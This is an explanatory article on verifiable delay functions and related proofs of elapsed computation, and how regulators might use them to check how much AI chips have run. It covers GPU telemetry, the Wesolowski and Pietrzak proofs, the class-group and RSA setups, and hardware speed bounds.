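# Verifiable delay functions and proofs of elapsed computation as evidence of AI hardware use

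## What a verifier wants to know about AI chips

Proofs of elapsed computation let a computer's operator give an outsider evidence that a machine has spent time or effort on a calculation. The best known uses a verifiable delay function (VDF), a function that takes a set number of sequential steps to compute and whose result is quick to check. Cryptographers devised most of these methods for other uses, such as public lotteries and cryptocurrencies. AI governance researchers have since proposed them for cases where a government, or one party to a treaty, wants to know how much another party's AI chips have run and may have no reason to believe the owner's account.

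The prover runs the hardware and makes claims about its use, and the verifier checks those claims. The prover might be an AI company, a cloud provider or a state with its own data centres; the verifier might be a regulator or a rival government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), says that the checking must not compromise the developer's security or proprietary information. This condition shapes much of the field, since a verifier with full access to the code and buildings would have much less need of cryptography.

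### Why rules on AI use hardware as a handle

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and a large amount of computation, which the policy literature calls compute. Unlike chips, data and algorithms are easy to copy and send abroad. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three properties that make compute easier to regulate. It is detectable, because a large training run needs a building full of machines and a lot of electricity. Training the language model BLOOM, for example, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Compute is also excludable, because a seller or a government can withhold chips from a buyer. Finally, it is quantifiable, because the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is a rough proxy for the resulting model's capability.

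Supply is also concentrated in one company, TSMC, which makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. A rule aimed at these chips can also avoid affecting other computing, because high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023 (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*).

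Governments already regulate AI through chips and computation. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into the country in 2024 and 2025. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Both kinds of rule depend on facts about the chips after their sale, and there are few ways to check those facts. Ansari compared the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on figures reported by the companies themselves. None had an independent technical way to confirm that those figures were accurate or that a developer had disclosed all of its training runs.

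### Why the owner's logs are weak evidence

Most AI accelerators, the chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, are graphics processing units (GPUs). Operators have plenty of data about their own chips. For example, the NVIDIA H100, a GPU widely used in data centres, has on-chip counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, link traffic and power.

Counter values can be falsified between the GPU and the verifier. Software on the host, which comprises the server's main processor, operating system and drivers, asks the GPU for the values and passes them on. Whoever administers the host can change that software. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, observe that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that the H100 has no sealed logging, meaning a record that the owner cannot alter unnoticed.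 The counters exist for debugging, as Ansari points out, and their designers had no reason to defend them against the chip's owner. An operator that wanted to conceal a week of training could install a driver that returns the readings of an idle week, and the verifier would receive plausible values in the correct format.

Better monitoring software does not change this. NVIDIA now offers a free service called Fleet Intelligence, which uses a small program on the host to send data on each GPU's power, temperature, utilisation and faults to a dashboard, where an owner can find a failing card. The service also includes attestation, in which the GPU signs measurements of its firmware and configuration with a key held in the device, and an NVIDIA server compares them with the expected values. A pass is good evidence that the chip is genuine and its firmware unmodified. However, the utilisation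 figures still come from the program on the host, and attestation is not available for Hopper, the H100's generation.

Hash functions, which most verification methods use, can correct one defect in a log by making later changes detectable. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the common SHA-256. Anyone can compute it quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, or two inputs that give the same one. Changing a single character of the input produces an unrelated string. The prover can therefore hash a log together with a random secret value and give the verifier only the result. This result, called a commitment, binds the prover to the log without revealing it. If the verifier later asks for the log of 3 March, the prover must produce the version it committed to, or the hashes won't match.

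A commitment prevents the prover from rewriting its records after a dispute begins. It does not help if the log was already false when the prover committed to it on 3 March, because the prover can keep presenting the same false log.

### The parts of a GPU

Instead of trusting the log, a verifier can give the chip a task and check the answer and how long it took to arrive. What this test can detect depends on which part of the GPU the task uses.

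The thousands of general-purpose cores, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores, do ordinary arithmetic and logic. Hashing runs on them, and so does the repeated squaring of large numbers in the VDFs that Monfared and colleagues implemented. Tensor cores are separate units that multiply and add blocks of matrices at very high speed. Matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models, according to studies that Monfared and colleagues cite, so the work a regulator cares about happens mostly in the tensor cores. A test that occupies only the general-purpose cores gives little direct information about the tensor cores.

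High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor in the same package and holds the model while it runs. The host link, usually PCIe, connects the GPU to the server's main processor and memory, and is much slower than HBM. Data fetched over this link arrives measurably late, so a verifier can use timing to test whether the data was in the chip's own memory.

### An example cluster

Suppose that a prover declares a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which trains one model for 90 days. The simplest measure of what the prover had at its disposal is the chip-hour, one accelerator available for one hour, whether busy or idle:

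10,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 21.6 million chip-hours

The usual measure of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. In its main server version an H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion of these a second (9.89 × 10¹⁴) on its tensor cores, with 16-bit numbers. Large training runs fall well short of the peak, since chips wait for data and for one another, and the example assumes that this one reaches 40% of it. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, which gives:

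10,000 chips × 7,776,000 s × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about three times the EU's threshold, which the cluster would cross on its thirtieth day.

A verifier who has counted the chips and the days can calculate the maximum FLOP a cluster could have performed, but not how much it did perform. The same 21.6 million chip-hours would yield 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if every chip ran at its peak throughout, and none if the cluster stood idle. The maximum also depends on the number format, because an H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

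### Five claims that often run together

A prover who states that this cluster trained a declared model for 90 days is making five claims at once:

1. Time passed. At least 90 days went by between the start of the run and its end.
2. A processor was busy. The chips were executing something during those days.
3. Somebody did a given amount of work, here 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
4. These particular chips did it, the 10,000 H100s on the prover's list.
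5. The work had a given purpose, which was to train the declared model.

Strong evidence for one of these can leave the others open. A VDF bears most directly on the passing of time, and even there what it can show is limited. *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (Yesmukhanov and Tlessova, 2026) analyses a protocol that ties a VDF to an unpredictable value released at a known moment. If we assume a limit on how fast any machine can take the steps, a correct answer shows that somebody spent a certain time computing after that moment. The paper states that this does not identify who computed the answer or rule out outsourcing. One processor in another country could supply the evidence while all 10,000 H100s were switched off or training something else.

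A GPU that is reported as busy may be doing little work. The utilisation percentage in NVIDIA's standard tools is the share of time in which at least one program was running on the GPU, however little of the chip the program used, so a GPU can show 100% while its tensor cores do nothing. The amount of work also does not determine how long it took. At the example's efficiency, 90,000 chips would complete its 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ten days. Work puzzles are tasks whose solution shows statistically that a certain amount of parallel computation took place, but they do not by themselves show where it took place.

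To count chips, a verifier must be able to tell them apart. If one GPU can answer challenges for two, a prover might declare 10,000 chips, have 5,000 of them answer every challenge, and use the rest as it likes. The usual remedy is to put a secret key in each device, which can sign answers to challenges or, in a chip designed for it, meter readings. The verifier then has to trust whoever built the device and installed the key.

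The purpose of a computation is the hardest thing to establish with a clock or a counter. Training a model and running it for customers (inference) both consist largely of matrix multiplications, and a FLOP count does not distinguish them. O'Gara and colleagues therefore separate compute accounting, which concerns only the quantity of computation, from workload classification, which determines whether a job is AI at all and, if so, which stage of a model's life it belongs to. They treat verifying the properties of the model and its training data as a further problem, which they call detailed workload verification. Even a perfectly reliable meter would solve only compute accounting.

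### Showing that nothing else ran

All five claims concern something that happened, but an agreement to limit AI development usually needs assurance that something did not happen, which is harder to get. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) describes a verifier who distrusts the operator's declaration and must check that the GPU runs nothing undeclared, particularly hidden training.

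In the example, even if the prover could prove every one of its 3.1 × 10²⁵ declared operations, the ceiling set by the chip-hours would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ higher. Much or all of this gap may be the ordinary waiting that keeps any real training run below its peak, but a verifier cannot tell how much from the two totals alone. The totals also exclude any chips missing from the list. Another 1,000 H100s in an undeclared building, at the same 40% utilization, would add 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the 90 days.

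A verifier needs a complete inventory of chips, a record of how each one was used every hour, and a way to check that record without relying on the prover's word. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their GPU-hours and publish how they divide them, with idle time (spare machines, downtime, racks not yet in use) as its own category. They argue that their baseline version, without stronger auditing, would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown. Kimpson checks from outside the software, using a probe on the GPU's power supply that the operator cannot touch. Monfared and colleagues time the chip's answers to puzzles, because a late answer may mean that other work is competing for the same cores or memory.

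### How far anyone has adopted these proofs

As far as public sources show, no government or treaty body was using any of these proofs to check AI hardware use by early December 2026. The published implementations are research prototypes. Monfared and colleagues, whose February 2026 paper is the main one aimed at GPU governance, present their measurements as heuristic indicators, not as proofs. Kimpson's experiment, from late November, used a single H200, a chip closely related to the H100. Ansari lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research and development. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) judged that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

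Outside AI, delay proofs lack a common standard. According to an Internet-Draft posted in January 2026 with the IETF (2026), which writes technical standards for the internet, a client has no standardised way to prove that a minimum of real time has elapsed without revealing its identity, relying on a trusted clock or staying connected throughout. The draft proposes using a VDF to do this.

Industry and legislators have moved faster on related questions. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a given model produced a given response, but these provide almost no evidence of how long the chips ran. In the US Congress, the Chip Security Act would require checks on where advanced chips are, which would not show what the chips had run. It was still a bill in mid-November, when Representative Bill Foster said that NVIDIA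 had privately told him it could do what the bill asks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In March, the industry's trade association had called the same requirements "potentially infeasible".

Experts disagree about whether and how soon hardware could support verification between states. In 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars for production at scale to total impossibility.

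## How a verifiable delay function works

A calculation can serve as evidence that time has passed only if, unlike a training run, it cannot be sped up by adding hardware. The best-known VDFs repeatedly square a large number, which appears to meet this condition because each step needs the result of the previous one.

### The time-lock puzzle

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a set time had passed. A bidder could then seal an offer until an auction closed, or a diarist could lock away a diary for fifty years. They rejected the obvious method, which is to encrypt with a key short enough for a computer to find by trial and error in about the right time. A thousand computers can divide up the possible keys and finish a thousand times sooner, and a lucky guesser might finish almost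 at once.

Their own method uses modular arithmetic, in which one divides each result by a fixed number N and keeps only the remainder (written "mod N"). The puzzle's maker chooses two large secret primes and publishes their product N, a starting number g and a number of steps T. The solver squares g, takes the remainder, squares that, and continues until it has done T squarings. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so the result is:

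y = g^(2^T) mod N

The maker adds y to the key that unlocks the message and publishes the sum, so a reader who wants the key has to find y.

For example, if N = 77, g = 4 and T = 5, the sequence is 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so y is 16. The second squaring gives 16² = 256, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 77. The sequence repeats quickly because 77 is tiny. In practice, N has at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, and T may be around a billion.

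The maker can skip the squarings. The powers of 4 mod 77 belong to a group, a set in which multiplying or dividing any two members gives another member. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can calculate the number of members, called the group's order, as (7 − 1)/2 × (11 − 1)/2 = 15. The powers of 4 return to 1 at the 15th power and then repeat, so only the remainder of the exponent mod 15 matters. The exponent here is 2⁵ = 32, and 32 mod 15 = 2, so the maker only has to calculate 4² = 16.

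With a 2,048-bit N and a billion squarings, this shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications. A solver who has only N would first have to find the order, which is as hard as factoring N.

The puzzle has a weakness as evidence for outsiders because only its maker can check an answer quickly, and everyone else must repeat the squarings. VDFs let anyone check the answer quickly. According to *About VDFs*, a background page from Supranational, which has designed VDF hardware, Dan Boneh of Stanford and others defined VDFs in June 2018, and Krzysztof Pietrzak and Benjamin Wesolowski independently published constructions the same month.

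### The definition

A VDF consists of three algorithms, which Boneh, Bünz and Fisch (2024), in *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation*, describe as follows:

- **Setup** takes a security level and a number of steps T, and produces public parameters. For repeated squaring these are the group (fixed by N), a hash function and T itself.
- **Evaluation** takes the parameters and an input x, and produces an output y and a proof. The prover runs it, and it takes slightly more than T steps.
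- **Verification** takes the parameters, x, y and the proof, and accepts or rejects. Its running time may grow only with the logarithm of T, so that doubling the delay hardly lengthens the check.

In the repeated-squaring version, evaluation begins by hashing x to get the starting number g. Without the hash, a prover could build new outputs from old ones, for example by multiplying the outputs for 3 and 5 to get the output for 15 without squaring anything. In a 2019 talk, *Verifiable delay functions*, Boneh recommended a hash output of about a thousand bits, because a shorter number is too often a product of small primes whose outputs a prover could have prepared.

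The definition also requires sequentiality, which means that nobody can find y in much less time than T successive steps take, even with a very large number of processors and a long time to study the parameters before x arrives. This requirement applies to an input chosen at random. If the prover can predict x, it can do all the squarings in advance, so the verifier has to send a fresh challenge, which is an unpredictable value released at a known time.

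Soundness means that nobody can feasibly produce a proof that the verifier will accept for a wrong output. Evaluation always gives the same y for the same x, so a sound VDF has only one acceptable output for each input, a property called uniqueness. Several proofs of that output may still exist. A public lottery needs uniqueness because a second valid output would let somebody choose the winner. A verifier who only wants to know that a chip took T steps doesn't need it, unless the output also serves as the next challenge, in which case the prover could try several outputs and keep the most convenient.

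### Wesolowski's proof

Wesolowski (2018), in *Efficient verifiable delay functions*, found a way to prove y with a single extra number. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The prover sends y.
2. The verifier picks a large prime ℓ at random and sends it to the prover.
3. The prover divides 2^T by ℓ, which gives a whole-number quotient q and a remainder r. It sends p = g^q mod N.
4. The verifier calculates r = 2^T mod ℓ for itself, and accepts if p^ℓ × g^r = y mod N.

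The check works because 2^T = qℓ + r. Raising p to the power ℓ gives g^(qℓ), and multiplying that by g^r gives g^(2^T). The verifier doesn't need to write out 2^T, which would be about 1.07 billion bits long for T = 2³⁰. It can find r in about 30 multiplications by taking the remainder modulo ℓ after each one. The exponents ℓ and r are at most a few hundred bits long, so computing the two powers also takes little computation.

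In the toy case, suppose the verifier picks ℓ = 7. Since 32 = 4 × 7 + 4, both q and r are 4, and the prover sends p = 4⁴ mod 77 = 25. The verifier calculates 25⁷ mod 77 = 53 and 4⁴ mod 77 = 25. It multiplies them to get 1,325, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 77, matching y.

The prover must commit to y before it learns ℓ. If it knew in advance that ℓ would be 7, it could choose p = 1 and claim that y = 1⁷ × 4⁴ = 25. This false claim would pass the check even though the prover had not squared anything.

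In many uses, no verifier is present to pick ℓ, so the prover derives it by hashing y together with the other public values, a standard technique called the Fiat-Shamir transformation. A dishonest prover can then retry in private. Boneh and colleagues describe an attack in which the prover collects many primes, then keeps altering a false output in a controlled way until the hash yields one of them. If ℓ comes from a set of about 2¹²⁸ primes, the attack takes roughly 2⁶⁴ operations, which they consider practical. Using a 256-bit prime for ℓ fixes this. The smaller set is still safe when a verifier picks ℓ and sends it directly to the prover.

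Soundness also depends on the secrecy of the group's order. A prover who knows that the toy group has order 15 can calculate the seventh root of any number in it. To pass off 9 as the output, this prover needs a p for which p⁷ × 25 mod 77 = 9, and finds p = 60. The verifier calculates 60⁷ mod 77 = 25 and 25 × 25 mod 77 = 9, and accepts. Anyone who knows the factors of N can therefore skip the delay and also produce valid-looking proofs for wrong outputs.

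### Pietrzak's halving proof

Pietrzak's proof repeatedly halves the claim until it is small enough to check directly. In the toy case with T = 4, the correct output is 4. The prover sends the midpoint m = 25, which is the value after two squarings. This splits the original claim into two shorter claims, that two squarings lead from 4 to 25 and that two more lead from 25 to 4.

Checking both would take as long as checking the original, so the verifier merges them. It picks a random number s, and both sides calculate a new start and a new output:

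g′ = g^s × m mod N

y′ = m^s × y mod N

If both short claims are true, two squarings must lead from g′ to y′. With s = 3, g′ is 4³ × 25 = 60 and y′ is 25³ × 4 = 53 (both mod 77). Squaring 60 gives 58, and squaring 58 gives 53, which matches y′. To pass, a prover who lied about either half would have had to guess s when it sent m, and real systems draw s from about 2¹²⁸ possibilities. The prover and verifier repeat the halving until a single squaring remains, which the verifier does itself.

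The formulas that Boneh and colleagues give for both methods lead to the following costs when T is 2³⁰ and N has 2,048 bits:

| | Wesolowski | Pietrzak |
|---|---|---|
| Size of proof | 1 number (256 bytes) | 30 numbers (about 7.7 kilobytes) |
| Verifier's main work | 2 powers with short exponents | about 60 powers with short exponents |
| Prover's extra work | about 1 billion multiplications | about 65,000 operations |

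If each of the 10,000 H100s in the example cluster sent one proof, the verifier would receive 2.6 megabytes with Wesolowski's method or 77 megabytes with Pietrzak's, and could easily handle either. The methods differ more in the work they require of the prover. A single processor would spend about as long on Wesolowski's proof as on the delay. Unlike the squarings, this extra work can be divided efficiently among processors, and with a hundred of them it adds only about 1% to the total time. Pietrzak's prover avoids most of this extra work by storing about 33,000 intermediate values as it goes, which take up about 8 megabytes.

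The methods also rest on different assumptions. Wesolowski's is sound if nobody can choose a number and then compute its ℓ-th root for a random ℓ picked afterward. Pietrzak's needs only the assumption that nobody can find an element of low order, which is a number other than 1 that equals 1 when raised to some small power. Boneh and colleagues show that any group that satisfies Wesolowski's assumption also satisfies Pietrzak's, but nobody knows whether the reverse is true.

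The number −1 is an element of low order that is always easy to find, because −1 times −1 is 1. In the toy case, a prover with the output 16 and its honest proof 25 can subtract both from 77 to get a false output, 61, and a proof of it, 52. The check accepts this proof because an odd power preserves the minus sign. Implementers prevent this by treating each number and its negative as the same element. The prover in this example has still done all the squarings, so the output is no longer unique but the prover hasn't avoided the delay.

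### Hash chains and proofs of sequential work

A simpler way to make a calculation sequential is to hash the challenge, hash the result, and continue for T rounds. This hash chain needs no secret primes or number theory, but it has no short proof, so a verifier has to repeat the chain to check it.

The verifier can repeat the chain faster than the prover computed it if the prover supplies intermediate values. With 1,000 evenly spaced values from a one-hour chain, 1,000 processors can each repeat one segment and finish in 3.6 seconds. The total work is still an hour of processor time, so checking every chain from a large cluster this way would take about as much computation as the prover used.

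Checking a random sample of the segments takes less computation than checking them all, but it is unsafe. A prover can invent the value halfway along the chain and have one processor work up to that point while another works onward from it. This halves the time the chain takes, and only the segment that ends at the invented value is false. A verifier who checks 10 segments out of 1,000 has a 1% chance of finding that segment.

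Proofs of sequential work let the verifier safely check only a random sample of the prover's hashes. The prover computes many hashes, each of which takes several earlier ones as input. They are so heavily cross-linked that even if the prover fakes a sizeable fraction, the rest still contain a long chain that must be computed in order. The prover then sends a commitment to all the hashes, and the verifier asks to see a few at random along with their inputs. A prover who faked enough hashes to save much time will almost certainly fail this check.

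However, the result is not unique. A prover can change the final output by altering one hash, and will probably escape detection. Boneh remarked that VDFs are hard to build because they require both sequentiality and uniqueness. A proof of sequential work may be enough if the verifier wants only evidence of elapsed computation.

### Who should know the factors of N

Whoever generates N by multiplying two primes knows its factors. If the prover does it, the VDF is worthless as evidence. If an outside body does it, both sides must trust that body to destroy every copy of the primes, an arrangement cryptographers call a trusted setup. A group of parties, which could include rival governments, can reduce the risk by running a joint protocol that produces N without revealing the factors to any one of them.

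Another option is to pick a large number at random and hope that nobody can factor it. Boneh estimated that such a number would need to be 30,000 to 40,000 bits long. Boneh and colleagues consider this impractical, because a parallel machine would have too many ways to speed up each squaring at that length.

Class groups avoid the problem. A class group (the class group of an imaginary quadratic number field) is more abstract than the numbers mod N, but one can multiply and square its elements in the same way. A single prime number determines the group, and for a large prime nobody knows an efficient way to find the group's order. Anyone can therefore create a suitable group in public, with no secret factors to destroy. A verifier could change groups every few minutes.

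However, class groups are slower than the RSA group (the numbers mod N) and less well understood. Boneh said in 2019 that their operations had been about 20 times slower, and that newer programs seemed to have cut this to about 5 times. He added that nobody knew how much parallel hardware could speed them up. Some primes also give weak groups. When the prime is one less than a power of two, there is a recipe for finding an element of low order. Other class groups often contain such elements too, and Boneh and colleagues say there has been little research on how hard they are to find. With an element of order three, a prover could get a wrong output past Pietrzak's check about one time in three.

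The factors of N can also be useful if the verifier holds them. A regulator that tests one company's chips can generate N itself, keep its prime factors secret, and calculate each correct answer in a few thousand multiplications, so the prover does not need to make a proof. Wesolowski built his scheme as a "trapdoor" VDF, which the holder of a secret can evaluate quickly. He obtained an ordinary VDF by setting it up so that nobody knows the secret. The timed GPU puzzles of Monfared and colleagues involve just two parties, so they could use the trapdoor.

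The arrangement is less useful when the regulator has to convince others. A regulator with the factors could produce correct answers in the prover's name, or leak the factors to a company it favoured, so a third country would have little reason to accept its records. Rival states could each generate an N and use it to challenge the other, but an international body settling a dispute between them would want a VDF whose secret nobody knew.

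### Whether squaring is really sequential

Nobody has proved that T squarings require T successive steps. Rivest and colleagues wrote in 1996 that they knew of no obvious way to parallelise the process to any large degree, and in 2024 Boneh and colleagues still said only that it is believed to be sequential. In partial support, Rotem and Segev proved that any substantial speed-up that uses only ordinary arithmetic operations, and ignores how the numbers are written, would also give a way to factor N. The theorem doesn't cover algorithms that use the numbers' digits, so one of those could in principle be faster.

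Parallel hardware can speed up each squaring, because a chip can split one large multiplication into many small ones and do them at the same time. Supranational and its partners designed a fast squaring algorithm that works this way, and a programmable chip running it solved a time-lock puzzle of Rivest's that had gone unsolved for twenty years. Converting a VDF's step count into seconds therefore requires a further assumption about the speed of the fastest available machine.

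Other candidates for a sequential function have fared worse. One family combines an iterated calculation, much like a hash chain, with a SNARK, a short general-purpose proof that a program ran correctly. Making a SNARK for an ordinary hash chain takes longer than computing the chain, so designers looked for steps that were slow to compute but easy to prove. In *MinRoot*, Khovratovich, Maller and Tiwari (2022) proposed one for the Ethereum blockchain and offered bounties for progress in attacking it. Each round of MinRoot takes a root of a number modulo a fixed 256-bit prime. Finding the root takes about 256 successive squarings, while checking it only requires raising the answer to a small power.

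MinRoot's designers claimed security against attackers with up to 2¹²⁸ processors, but that claim failed when Leurent (2024), in *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions*, presented a way to calculate the root in parallel. If a number is a product of small primes, its root is the product of their roots, which an attacker can look up in a table prepared beforehand. Most numbers are not products of small primes, but many processors can search at once for a related number that is. A post on Ethereum's research forum, *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, gives the requirements as 2²⁵ processors (about 34 million) and 2⁴⁰ memory, and describes the attack as the result of three days' work by leading cryptographers. The attack also disproved the assumption behind two older candidates, Sloth++ and VeeDo.

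Such a machine would be very hard to build, since its processors would have to exchange results in less time than one root takes. The attack is also impractical against a 2,048-bit N, because numbers of that length almost never factor into small primes. But it does show that untested claims of sequentiality are unreliable. Sloth++ dates from 2018, and its assumption went unbroken for about five years mainly because few people had tried to break it. Repeated squaring, by contrast, has been a public target since 1996.

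### Quantum computers and the limits of hash functions

A sufficiently large quantum computer would break every VDF based on a group of unknown order, including those that use class groups. A prover with such a computer could use Shor's algorithm to find the order efficiently, then take the shortcut and forge proofs as in the toy case. The threat is less urgent than for encryption, where an eavesdropper can store messages now and decrypt them decades later. An answer that a verifier received and timed in 2026 would remain good evidence even if somebody built the computer in 2040.

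A VDF built only from hash functions would be attractive because they have no comparable quantum weakness. Guan, Riazanov and Yuan (2025), in *Breaking Verifiable Delay Functions in the Random Oracle Model*, proved that such a VDF is impossible in that model, an idealised setting that treats a hash function as a huge table of random values. Anyone can look up an entry but nobody can predict one, and an algorithm's work is the number of entries it reads.

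Guan and colleagues take their intuition from an older result about yes-or-no functions: a value with a short proof cannot be very hard to find. If reading 1,000 entries is always enough to prove the value, then some procedure can find it by reading at most a million, the square of 1,000. A function that can be checked quickly can therefore be evaluated fairly quickly, even if the honest method takes a trillion look-ups, and the delay disappears. This simple version of the argument covers functions with only one acceptable output. Extending it to real VDFs was harder, where wrong outputs with valid proofs may exist and security requires only that nobody can feasibly find one.

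The theorem applied to VDFs whose setup uses only public random choices. Abusalah, Azari and colleagues (2025), in *Impossibility of VDFs in the ROM*, extended it to setups that use secret random choices, so having a trusted party run the setup does not get around the impossibility.

These results do not break any VDF in use, despite the paper's title. They rule out designs that use a hash function, treated as a black box, as their only source of difficulty. Repeated squaring is unaffected because its delay comes from the group. A hash chain with a SNARK also remains possible because the SNARK deals with the hash function's internal operations, not just its inputs and outputs. Proofs of sequential work are unaffected too, because their outputs are not unique. A verifier worried about quantum computers could use one today.

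Guan and colleagues conclude that a VDF that resists quantum computers will need to rely on more structured assumptions, such as the difficulty of certain problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Osadnik, Kaviani and colleagues (2025) implemented a VDF of this kind in *Papercraft*.

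## From sequential steps to elapsed time

To convert a VDF's T steps into seconds, a verifier has to assume a rate bound, the greatest number of steps per second that any available machine can perform. *Low-Latency Design and Implementation of the Squaring in Class Groups* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2023) describes this dependence on machine speed as common to all uses of VDFs. The rate bound comes from engineering rather than cryptography, and is based on measurements of known hardware and a judgment about what an adversary could have built in secret.

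### The minimum delay

Call the rate bound R. Since the steps cannot run in parallel, T of them take at least:

minimum delay = T / R seconds

With a rate bound of one million, for example, a billion steps take at least 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

A verifier that sets R too low credits the prover with more time than passed, so a careful verifier errs on the high side. Setting R too high credits the prover with less time than passed, which weakens the evidence but does not make it false. The honest prover is under-credited as a result, because its machine is usually slower than R. If R is ten times the honest machine's speed, each hour of honest computing certifies only six minutes. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) calls this ratio the adversary's speed-up factor.

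### How fast machines can take the steps

The most recent measurements are for class groups, which the cryptocurrency Chia uses for its VDFs. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Identity Creation*, ran Chia's software on a small rented cloud server and on one core of a laptop, and the laptop core was three times as fast. They also collected 362 public results from ordinary PC and server processors, with a median of 174,000 squarings a second. The fastest processor they found was about twice as fast as the median and eight times as fast as the cloud server.

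Custom chips are faster still. According to *Timelords*, a page of Chia's technical documentation, a cluster of three such chips can exceed a million squarings a second, and the chips have been in live use since October 2023. Maleki and colleagues allow for a hypothetical custom chip 28 times as fast as their cloud server, and warn that this is not an upper limit. Chia's chips are already about 22 times as fast as that server.

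Zhu and colleagues simulated a custom chip that squares 2,048-bit class-group elements 9.1 times as fast as a desktop processor. They assumed a 28-nanometre manufacturing process, which is several generations old. By their conversion, circuits on a 16-nanometre process are 2.5 times as fast, so the chip of an adversary with access to newer factories might be 20 or more times as fast as the desktop processor.

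Special hardware helps even more with the RSA group, whose steps are simpler. The best evidence is Rivest's 1999 puzzle, which required about 80 trillion squarings and went unsolved until 2019, when two solvers finished it within a month of each other. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) reports that the programmer Bernard Fabrot needed three years and three months with ordinary software, while a team using a programmable chip (FPGA) needed two months. Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* describes an FPGA that won a later competition and took 25.2 nanoseconds per squaring with a shorter, 1,024-bit N. Supranational's *Evaluator ASIC Design*, a plan for a custom chip, gives a tentative target of 2 nanoseconds with 2,048 bits.

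| Machine | Group | Squarings per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cloud server | Class, 1,024 bits | 46,000 | Maleki and colleagues |
| Laptop, one core | Class, 1,024 bits | 140,000 | Maleki and colleagues |
| Fastest known processor | Class | 360,000 | Maleki and colleagues |
| Three custom chips | Class | over 1 million | Chia |
| Desktop processor | Class, 2,048 bits | 55,000 | Zhu and colleagues |
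| Custom chip (simulated) | Class, 2,048 bits | 500,000 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Desktop processor | RSA, 2,048 bits | about 780,000 | Rivest |
| FPGA | RSA, 2,048 bits | about 15 million | Rivest |
| FPGA (competition winner) | RSA, 1,024 bits | about 40 million | Jane Street |
| Custom chip (design target) | RSA, 2,048 bits | 500 million | Supranational |

If someone built a chip that met the 2-nanosecond target, it would be about 640 times as fast as Fabrot's processor. A proof that took that processor 24 hours would then certify little more than two minutes of elapsed time. This is a reason to prefer class groups when the honest prover has only ordinary hardware, despite the doubts about their security.

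### The tenfold rule

A common rule of thumb from Supranational is that an attacker should not be able to evaluate a VDF more than, say, ten times faster than the general public. This is a requirement for a secure system, not an estimate of what attackers can do. The FPGA that Supranational and its partners used on Rivest's puzzle was nearly twenty times as fast as Fabrot's processor.

Rate bounds also go out of date. Rivest meant his puzzle to last 35 years, expecting chips to become about 13 times faster by 2012 and perhaps another five times faster by 2034. Fabrot solved it 15 years early on a consumer processor. Nobody had found a way to do the squarings in parallel, but in MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest said the time needed for each squaring had fallen much further than he predicted.

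Competition can quickly reduce the time per squaring. Supranational's *VDF FPGA Competition Round 1 Report* (2019) records that the best entry cut it from 50 to 28.6 nanoseconds in about ten weeks, although only two of the five teams submitted a fully working design. The later winner took 25.2 nanoseconds, using tables of remainders calculated in advance for one particular N. A verifier could hinder this approach by changing N often, but Zhu and colleagues cite another design that needs no tables and is only slightly slower.

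A treaty would therefore need a procedure for revising the rate bound. Old proofs would remain valid, because a machine built in 2030 cannot have computed an answer that the verifier received in 2026. An old proof would be unreliable only if a faster machine already existed in secret when the prover gave its answer.

Giving honest provers fast hardware would narrow the gap. Chia did this for its own network, pricing its first custom chips at $1,000 each (*We're Going to Ludicrous Speed*, 2023). If the prover used the fastest known machine and the verifier allowed for a secret one twice as fast, a day's computing would certify that at least 12 hours had passed. However, the proof would come from a special-purpose device beside the GPUs, so it would give no evidence that the GPUs had done anything.

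Another way is to choose steps that custom hardware can't speed up much. *PoSME* (Condrey, 2026) proposes a proof in which each step reads from unpredictable places in a large block of memory, and the contents of one place determine where to read next. Each read takes 40 to 50 nanoseconds in current computer memory, while the accompanying hash takes about 3, so faster arithmetic saves little time. Condrey estimates that a custom chip would be only about twice as fast as an ordinary computer.

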